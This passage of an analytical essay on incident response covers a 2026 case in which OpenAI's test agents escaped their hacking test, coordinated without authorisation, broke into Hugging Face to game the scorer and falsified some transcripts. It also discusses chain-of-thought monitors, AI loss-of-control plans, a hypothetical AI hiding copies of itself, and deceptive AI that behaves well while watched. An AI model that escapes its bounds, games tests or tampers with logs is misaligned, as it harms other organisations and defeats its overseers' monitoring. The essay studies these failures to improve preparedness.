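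OpenAI's failure to connect the two incidents is stranger. After 16 July, it knew that AI agents had broken into a company that hosts AI test material, and that its own agents had taken over an internal service less than two weeks before, yet it asked whether it was a victim. Gadi Evron, who led the Cloud Security Alliance's work on the incident, concludes that organisations have to start considering themselves as the potential attacker. Their playbooks could easily include a step for checking whether the agents could be their own when another company reports an attack by unidentified agents.

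### Whether a better trigger would have been enough

OpenAI's account somewhat supports the idea that it mainly lacked a good alarm. Before the incident, it had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, but they didn't run on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have flagged the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop a test.

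This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had studied the incident and improved the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour before testing them on the same case. Monitors that read transcripts also depend on those transcripts being accurate. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

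The stronger objection is that OpenAI's alarm worked on 27 June, the day after the agents took over the package service. People investigated promptly and correctly identified the message board and the route through the network. They then let the run continue, and a second alarm would have alerted the same people to the same facts.

The June decision perhaps didn't require anyone to recognise that the event was new. A blunt rule would have been enough, such as pausing any test whose agents communicate or connect in ways that nobody authorised. The responders could have applied it without working out what the agents were doing. Pausing the test would also have been cheap. To use invented numbers, if a pause cost $50,000 in delayed research and would prevent a $10 million break-in at another company, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in was above 0.5%. No customer depended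 on ExploitGym, so the on-call staff didn't face the usual worry about taking a profitable service offline.

An alarm or a pause rule could not have helped with the restart on 7 July, because OpenAI had already stopped the tests. Someone had to decide whether the danger was over. The security responders asked whether they had closed the hole, which is the right question after most break-ins. To ask whether the agents would look for another hole, they needed to see the episode as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Even if OpenAI had paused the run on 27 June, repaired the flaw and restarted a few days later, much the same attack might have followed.

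Even here, the insight didn't require genius, because OpenAI had spent a decade studying models that cheat on tests, and a team had watched an agent get round its restrictions in May. The novelty was mostly the combination of many agents sharing their discoveries and a security team handling behaviour that alignment researchers would have found easier to interpret. Requiring an alignment researcher to approve any restart might have led someone to ask the right question, though it couldn't have guaranteed the right answer.

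### A forecast event and an awkward category

Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting". OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety or security incident.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because people can forecast a kind of event for years and still find the first case unprecedented. Hugging Face also said that the attack differed in one important way from anything it had handled before, and ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* quotes its chief executive, Clement Delangue, calling it "an unprecedented event". OpenAI's first statement also used the word "unprecedented".

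The rest of the difference comes from the situation each company faced. Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion. The intruder was unusually fast and left confusing evidence, but a company removes an AI intruder much as it removes a human one, by cutting its access and replacing what it has stolen. The surprise was that the commercial models refused to help, in a part of the response that the forecasts had apparently not covered. OpenAI's staff were dealing with their own models, which had done something close to what a hacking test required. The security team could reasonably see a software flaw, and the researchers could see a model cheating, which they were used to, and neither interpretation called for stopping everything.

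The intrusion therefore fit a category that the victim had expected, but it fell between the categories of the company it came from. Anyone counting unexpected AI failures would have to decide which company's view to record.

### OpenAI's new protocol

In August, OpenAI announced that it was adding a misalignment escalation and response protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol makes four changes.

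| Change | What OpenAI intends to specify | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Which behaviours staff must escalate, and the response at each level of severity | How severe a case is, and what to do about behaviour that isn't listed |
| Escalation route | How an alert or an employee's observation reaches the right people | Whether something odd is worth reporting |
| Ownership | Which teams must take part in the response | Whose interpretation to accept when specialists disagree |
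| Decision rights | Who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart | How much evidence justifies a restart |

OpenAI's examples of triggers are attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. All of these happened in the summer of 2026, and the changes would probably have helped. A working escalation route could have brought the May observation to the security team, the unauthorised coordination that responders found in June is now a listed trigger, and alignment specialists would have been part of the July response. But OpenAI says that future incidents may not resemble this one, and a list based on the last incident is a weak guide to recognising the next. The broadest trigger, an attempt to get round a boundary, is therefore likely to be the most useful.

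A separate rule may matter more than any of the four changes. For the most severe alerts from the new monitors, OpenAI pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the default that apparently applied in June, when on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test.

On 19 July, such a rule could have brought the pause before the agents began reading the stored secrets at 14:43. If the 12:03 alert had paged someone immediately, the pause would have come by 12:33. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and even with that delay, the pause would have come by about 13:03. However, the alert came from an ordinary security monitor and concerned the use of credentials, so OpenAI might not have put it in the most severe class.

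The June alert shows a gap in the wording. The agents really were probing the network, so the alert wasn't a false positive. The responders understood what the agents were doing and decided it was acceptable. If staff may call an alert false when the behaviour is real but seems normal for a hacking test, they could make the same decision again, well within 30 minutes. OpenAI could close the gap by requiring a pause for any confirmed breach of a test's boundaries, whatever the test is meant to measure.

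The rule will also produce unnecessary pauses, and how staff react to them may determine whether the rule lasts. Suppose the monitors page someone ten times a week and nine of those alerts are harmless. After eight weeks, a responder will have seen 72 harmless alerts and eight serious ones, and may start to clear them without investigating. Researchers whose experiments keep stopping will have reasons to encourage this. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often the monitors page staff or how often staff then pause a run.

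OpenAI plans to rely less on the responders. It is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't answer quickly, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for anyone. This would remove the decision that went wrong on 27 June, but people would still have to make the one that went wrong on 7 July, because somebody would need to explain why the agents had broken out before letting them start again.

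## When there is little time or no way back

Responders need time to act and a working state to restore, whether they follow a playbook, improvise or use a general procedure. Hugging Face had both in July 2026, because the agents were inside its systems for two and a half days and it could rebuild its machines from clean copies. The wholesaler's engineer also has both, and the worst she is likely to face is a few unwanted discounts. But some failures do most of their damage before anyone understands them, and a few might leave nobody able to recover.

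### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital Americas, a US broker, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software followed fixed instructions and was not AI. The case matters for AI because the software acted far faster than people could follow, and staff had to find the fault while the software was running.

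Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the failure began with an update to Knight's router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The update reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without checking that Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, a technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one, and Knight didn't require a second person to check.

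From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks.

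Senior staff saw positions building up in one account when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected them from several sources. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring tool raised no alarm and didn't display the limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

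Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident, and none for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. New orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers as well.

The technicians improvised by rolling back the latest change, a standard remedy and usually a good first guess. At Knight, however, the new code was sound, and rolling back left the dangerous old code in place. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped new trades from adding to the losses, whichever version was at fault. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance "as to when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings,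 in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the markets.

The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so a good playbook could have prevented most of them. If staff following one had needed five minutes to recognise the problem and disconnect the router, Knight might have lost about $51 million, although the figure would have depended on share prices when it sold its unwanted holdings. An automatic stop could have prevented nearly all of the losses. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, or roughly $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes, and at that rate the account would have passed its $2 million limit within about a second.

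Knight also had no earlier state to restore. Even a perfect repair of the software would have left the firm owning the shares.

### Playbooks that a machine carries out

An automatic halt is a playbook that a machine carries out. People decide beforehand what triggers the halt, what it does and who may restart the system. Gruetzemacher cites stock exchanges that stop trading when prices fall rapidly, power grids that disconnect equipment when the frequency becomes abnormal, and nuclear reactors that shut themselves down when readings leave the safe range. For AI, he suggests automatic kill switches and limits on how quickly a system may make decisions on its own.

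The best triggers don't depend on knowing the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, such a control would have detected the problem even if nobody knew about Power Peg. The wholesaler could also have software, rather than the engineer, act on its triggers. If the software suspended the agent's email when it tried to contact a sixth outsider within an hour, five suppliers would receive offers instead of forty.

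Halting the system slows a fast incident enough for people to follow a playbook or improvise, although it repairs nothing. People can still make mistakes after the halt. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut itself down within seconds, but the operators then cut off its cooling water.

Automatic halts can also be mistakes. In an invented example, the wholesaler's monitor checks the agent every hour, or 8,760 times a year. It catches 95% of the four real problems each year and goes off by mistake in 0.5% of ordinary hours. It will therefore halt the agent about 48 times a year, and about 44 of those halts will be mistakes. If a halt blocks only the agent's email, a mistake might cost $200 and a correct halt might save $3,000. The mistakes would cost about $8,800 a year and the correct halts would save about $11,400, so the monitor would be worth having. If each halt also stops the payments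 and a mistake costs $5,000, the mistakes would cost about $219,000 a year. A company can therefore use a more sensitive trigger if each halt blocks less of what the agent does.

Some failures would never trigger the monitor, such as an agent writing to four suppliers an hour. Stopping isn't always safe, either. Gruetzemacher wants a system to disconnect by default if its circuit breaker fails. That suits a trading router, but a robotaxi that stops in the road can block an ambulance.

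### Three plans for regaining control

Researchers have also written plans for incidents in which an AI system escapes control altogether. They had little experience to draw on, and their plans differ most on when people should act.

In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) cover detection, escalation and containment. They want developers to write and practise escalation protocols and to prepare quick, flexible containment measures. They want governments to consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and help track computing power. But they found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Tests before release may also miss the danger, because models can behave differently when tested.

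*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in November 2025 under another title) proposes a trigger that operates before any incident. A developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and commits in advance to specific safeguards if a model passes a threshold. In effect, a model's abilities trigger the playbook, rather than a failure. Zhang and colleagues place it in the prevention and monitoring phases of China's emergency law, which come before response and recovery. They compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. If an emergency does happen, they suggest that developers withdraw the model and that computing providers cut off the hardware it would need to spread.

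China also has official guidance on the later phases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules so far mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophes.

Companies also have to keep their advance commitments under competitive pressure. Twenty companies promised at a Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so by December 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one company's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on.

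Gruetzemacher classifies incidents by cause and severity. He would use circuit breakers for accidental losses of control, which may happen because AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene or because people come to depend on them too much. In an adversarial loss of control, where a system works against the people trying to stop it, he would escalate in steps and keep each step in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. The mildest incidents, Class 0, require closing one data centre at most. Class 1 justifies shutting down computing clusters or parts of networks. Class 2 justifies shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, which could itself harm billions of people. He generally rules out automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive.

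| | Somani and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Warning signs, on criteria that governments and developers have yet to agree | A model passes a threshold in tests for dangerous abilities | Preset limits for accidents; verified threats for adversaries |
| Who acts | Developers, governments and national AI safety institutes | Mainly developers, overseen by regulators and helped by computing providers | Operators, national authorities or several governments, depending on severity |
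| Main measures | Practised escalation, mandatory reporting, fast containment | Safeguards for each threshold, withdrawal of models, cutting off hardware | Circuit breakers or stepwise escalation; stronger infrastructure beforehand |
| Acknowledged limits | Containment may fail if a system gains many resources before anyone notices | More concerned with prevention than with rescue | Omits detection, verification and international coordination |

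All three plans are least developed on when to stop a particular system, the decision that OpenAI's staff got wrong in June 2026. Developers can use an ability threshold to decide when a model needs more care, but an engineer who sees the model behaving oddly needs a rule for deciding whether to stop it right then.

Gruetzemacher's framework addresses that moment, but it shares a weakness with nuclear procedures from before 1979, because responders have to diagnose the cause before they can choose a response. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI and METR gave accounts five weeks apart that differed on the agents' goals. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling accidents from adversaries is very important and that he hasn't explained how to do it. A symptom-based version would have responders contain the system first and use the diagnosis to decide when to reopen.

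He also suggests that each class of containment should begin when the damage from the incident roughly matches the damage the containment would do. Taken literally, this rule is too late for an incident that is still growing. If shutting down a network would cost $50 billion, and an incident has done $1 billion of damage but doubles every hour, the damage will pass $50 billion within six hours. To act earlier, officials would have to rely on a forecast, which is harder to justify than acting on a loss that has already happened.

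Containment might then have to last a long time. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on many people's devices, along with a program that reads the news and reassembles them once people become less vigilant. The only sure remedy he offers is to keep some of the restrictions indefinitely.

### The case that there is no second attempt

Gruetzemacher has no response plan for cases where people can't regain control, since responders could do nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that these are the cases that matter.

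Engineers usually learn from failure. A reactor melts down, people study what happened, and the next reactor is safer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at nearly every mental task, because nobody would survive to study the failure. In their view, every test and every contained incident happens before an AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, but the safety methods have to work on the first AI that is.

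They see strong reasons to expect the methods to fail at that point. The new system will have options its predecessors lacked, so nobody will have tested how it behaves when it has them. If its aims conflict with people's, it has a reason to behave well for as long as people can stop it, so its good record will prove little. It could also learn about the response plans and wait until they no longer work. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They conclude that nobody should build such a system with present methods, and that governments should agree on a worldwide halt and monitor the chips the work requires.

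Someone who accepts this argument might think a recovery plan worse than useless, since it could be another of Lee Clarke's "fantasy documents".

Recovery doesn't have to fail often for the argument to matter. Suppose each loss of control has a 2% chance of being beyond recovery, and that the incidents are independent. Responders will succeed 98% of the time. Yet over 50 incidents, the chance that at least one is beyond recovery is

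1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

Responders could therefore have a long record of success and still face a high risk of disaster.

### Early and partial failures

People who favour response plans reply that the first systems to escape control may be far too weak to defeat humanity. One reason, which Gruetzemacher gives, is that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take a risk now instead of waiting. Ordinary security measures cut off the access of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Zhang and colleagues describe a milder case, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. China's computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or essential data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

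Supporters of response plans also think preparation can make some otherwise unrecoverable cases recoverable. Gruetzemacher draws on an argument from RAND research that people needn't outsmart a superintelligence if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits. For example, robots could stop working unless their hardware regularly received a cryptographic key from people, and power plants could have a manual shutdown that no hacker can bypass. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a system making a billion billion guesses a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one. The system might find a flaw in the cipher, since mathematicians assume most ciphers are secure but haven't proved it. Otherwise, it would have to steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over, and it could fail or be caught.

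In the invented example, if such measures cut the share of unrecoverable incidents from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of disaster over 50 incidents would fall from 64% to 22%. Halving the number of incidents through prevention would instead lower it to 40%. Both are worth doing, but neither would make the risk small. Gruetzemacher presents resilience as politically easier than a pause, but his proposals would require changes to robots and power systems around the world, and he is unsure which organisation could manage them.

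Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that every incident contained so far involved a system not yet capable of defeating human control. That is true, and it limits what the July intrusion can show. The agents contained then were mainly trying to fool a test's scorer, so the incident is weak evidence that people could contain a far more capable system determined to stay free. The evidence can't settle how many future failures will be beyond recovery. It gives overseers good reason to prepare for the earlier failures, but not to build a system they would otherwise consider too dangerous.

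Early failures also help only if people draw general lessons from them. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data left over from a weekend disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, as its router did ten months later.

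### The channel between the United States and China

No single government could reach all of a system that had spread across borders. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). The White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is almost identical but uses President Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two countries also set up regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI.

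On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents. He expected Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the new talks. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports these remarks and also says that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent spoke, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

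The public description therefore lacks most of what a playbook contains, though the governments may have agreed on more in private. They could take a trigger from existing rules, such as the four severity levels in China's guidelines or California's definition of a critical safety incident.

The channel couldn't help with a failure as fast as Knight's. Official reporting generally takes days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to Zhang and colleagues. The channel might be more useful for preventing a misunderstanding, which Bessent gave as one aim of the talks. If an escaped American model were attacking Chinese hospitals, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and an early message from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington would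 have to know that the model was American. In July, OpenAI took nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face to discover that the agents responsible were its own.

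## Whether people can be trained to improvise

Whoever answers the new AI channel between Washington and Beijing will have to improvise much of the response. Advocates of improvisation think capable people can do this. But a company that wants someone like Wagner Dodge, the veteran foreman at Mann Gulch, on call every night would have to train several such people.

### Surprising trained pilots

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers, but the rehearsals are usually predictable. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this prepares pilots for a real emergency. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a realistic simulator, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. All 18 responded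 correctly when an emergency unfolded as it did in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in forms they hadn't practised.

Much of the pilots' trouble was probably in recognising which emergency they faced, since they had just shown that they knew the right responses. Geven says people need to learn this skill. The junior employee who missed the alerts in the study by Stevens and colleagues lacked it too. Casner advises varying the drills and sometimes taking people by surprise.

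Dutch researchers tested this kind of training on 20 airline pilots, using a simulated light aircraft that most of them didn't know well. All 20 spent about half an hour practising with a failed engine or a faulty rudder. Ten knew in advance what would fail and met it in much the same form several times in a row. The researchers didn't tell the other ten what to expect and kept changing the order, timing and wind. Each pilot then took off, lost most of the power in one engine and later lost most of the rudder's effect, a combination nobody had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway. Only two of the other ten did, and four lost control in the air.

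The difference is 70 percentage points. With so few pilots, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 30 points to over 85, but even 30 would be a large improvement from half an hour's practice.

The same pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to their practice, an airspeed indicator that gradually began to read too low. The two groups coped about equally well. Those with varied training took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be chance. Varied practice had apparently taught the pilots how an aircraft behaves when its engines pull unevenly, and they could apply this to a new problem of the same type. The practice didn't noticeably make them better at handling surprises in general, although an experiment this small could miss a modest effect. The tests came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the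 benefit would last.

This suggests that the wholesaler should train its engineers on the many ways its own agents could misbehave, rather than send them on a course in creative thinking. An engineer who has seen an agent exceed its purpose in several different ways has a better chance of recognising a new one.

People may also be able to practise responding to surprise itself. In a study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, Gillen found that targeted training helped startled crews in two different scenarios. He thinks such training should focus on the first 30 seconds, but he hasn't tested whether its effect lasts. Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015) suggest why it might help in *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*. They use a model in which a difficult situation can improve people's performance if they believe they can manage it, while people who face a threat and doubt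 they can manage it become anxious and think less clearly. The researchers identified 212 errors by crews in 12 airline accidents, but couldn't separate the effects of stress from those of workload, time pressure and lack of practice.

### Breaking things on purpose

Software companies, unlike airlines, can practise on the real system. In fault injection, they deliberately break part of a working system to see whether the rest keeps working. The best-known tool is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during office hours, when engineers are available to respond. Because engineers know that any server may be shut down, they design their services to keep running without it.

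Netflix had a real test in September 2014, when Amazon had to restart many of the cloud servers it rents out. Netflix reported that the restart affected 218 of the more than 2,700 servers it used for one type of database, and that 22 of them failed to come back. Its software replaced them with very little human help, and the service stayed up. This good result is evidence about software, not about people's ability to improvise. Fault injection like Netflix's makes failures routine so that nobody has to improvise, which gives people little practice at it.

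Google's disaster exercises test people as well. Once a year, for several days, the company simulates a disaster, such as an earthquake that cuts off its Californian headquarters, and the remaining offices have to keep its services and business running. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, describes it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). In an early exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people tried to join, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40.

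In another exercise, a Google data centre had to run on its generators for a long time, and its staff needed to buy a lot of diesel without the usual approval from headquarters. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it, so they improvised and found an employee who offered to put a six-figure bill on his own credit card.

Both exercises revealed faults that someone reading the plan would probably have missed. There is much less evidence that such exercises make people better at handling real incidents. Netflix and Google have described their own successes, but neither has published a comparison with similar teams that didn't practise. The company in the study by Stevens and colleagues did far better after staged attacks, but it had also rewritten its playbooks. A large operator could test this by randomly assigning half its on-call teams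 to surprise drills and comparing how the two groups handled real incidents over the next year.

Operators could adapt the method to AI agents. The wholesaler might set up a test agent with fake suppliers, have a colleague secretly instruct it to start negotiating, and see how long the engineer takes to notice. The engineer would also find out whether she can block the agent's email without stopping payments.

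### Officials in invented AI crises

Governments have rehearsed AI incidents mainly through tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis. The US government held its first with the private sector on 13 June 2024. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts spent four hours working through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the organisers kept the details of the incident secret, as is usual.

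The exercises of 2025 and 2026 are better documented. *Infinite Potential*, by RAND researchers Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, the first in spring 2025. Participants play the president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

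The participants' biggest difficulty was that the right response depended on who the attacker was. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if an AI system was acting alone, and they thought it would be very hard to do both. Some groups therefore looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. This resembled a symptom-based procedure. But they doubted that the government could shut down selected machines or knew which ones to shut down.

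Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, simulated a different crisis with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Fifteen to twenty people at each session played cabinet ministers. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. After the ministers had considered how to put pressure on the developer, the organisers introduced an equally capable rival model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, which removed the leverage the ministers had been relying on. Participants spent time debating whether they had a national crisis at all, and afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance.

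Smaller exercises have covered similar problems. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a day-long workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office and a think tank held for about 30 people in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington that April, in which participants faced unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. In-Q-Tel, which published Brennen's guidebook, offers organisations a 60-minute role-play about a failing AI system.

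People who had to improvise in these exercises mostly asked for plans. Those in the RAND exercise wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis, and those in the European exercise wanted triggers and channels of communication. This is weaker evidence for playbooks than it looks, because RAND designed its exercise partly to find out which playbooks people thought were missing. Its participants also weren't typical of the people who would make decisions in a real crisis. By RAND's count, only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the same run, and most of the others were analysts.

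The exercises have a more basic limit as a test of training, because participants discussed shutting systems down but never had to do it, and the organisers didn't measure whether anyone performed better the next time. Two hours of discussion can show officials what they lack, but is unlikely to give them the varied practice that helped the pilots.

### How automation removes practice

Automation creates the need for people who can improvise, but it may also make people worse at improvising. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and their skills fade without use. Handling a failure also requires more skill than running the plant normally. The first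 operators of an automated plant may cope because they once ran it by hand, but later operators don't have that experience.

Bainbridge adds that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so operators need to learn general strategies as well as specific responses. She also finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack. She concludes that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in training, because they give people the least practice.

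Later work with pilots supports part of this. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that airline pilots could still control an aircraft by hand fairly well even if they seldom did so. They had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Stress also impairs these abilities most, so an emergency is likely to further weaken the skills that automation has already weakened.

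The best-known evidence about AI comes from a colonoscopy study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that points out possible polyps, but as part of a trial they used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

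The Polish result may not be a loss of skill, because other things also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. If AI helps doctors, as many trials have found, then a change in the patients or the workload may have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials exaggerate AI's benefit, because the doctors in them have become worse at working without it.

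The doctors also still did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so they are unlikely to have been out of practice. If AI did cause the drop, reduced attention seems a more likely explanation than the decline in unused skills that Bainbridge described. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may be less motivated and focused without it.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (*The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation among the possible explanations. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argue that doctors may have moved their effort to other parts of the examination. They consider this shift harmless as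 long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a published reply, three of the study's authors called it hypothesis-generating.

Two larger studies have since found no loss of skill. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. There were 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The research team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away.

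| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 4,712, half with AI | 5,013, about a third with AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | Before its arrival, then on days when it was off | In rooms that didn't have it, over three years | Before using it and after its removal |
| What doctors had to find | Adenomas | Adenomas | Polyps of at least 5 mm |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | 28.3% before and 27.2% after for experienced doctors; 31.9% and 36.3% for the others |

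Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. That could explain why the Norwegian and Polish results differ, but not why doctors in Japan, who also kept using AI, didn't get worse. The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes odds of detection up to 24% lower than before.

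A sudden AI failure is more like the Polish and Japanese situations, because it affects people who were relying on the AI the day before. Those two studies disagree, and the Japanese one is larger and longer. All three studies concern doctors who kept doing the whole examination themselves, with or without a machine pointing things out on the screen. A clerk whose company has handed every invoice to an AI agent no longer does the task at all, which is much closer to the situation that worried Bainbridge.

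An easy precaution is deliberate "AI-off practice", van de Sande and colleagues' term for regularly working with the system disabled. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, so that they can see any decline. At the wholesaler, a clerk could pay the invoices by hand one day a month. That would take 12 working days a year, and on the first, the clerk would probably discover an expired password or a missing bank authorisation.

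### What improvisers need besides skill

A well-trained engineer can still fail if she has nobody to call and nothing to work with. Four conditions matter most, and an organisation has to arrange all four before an incident.

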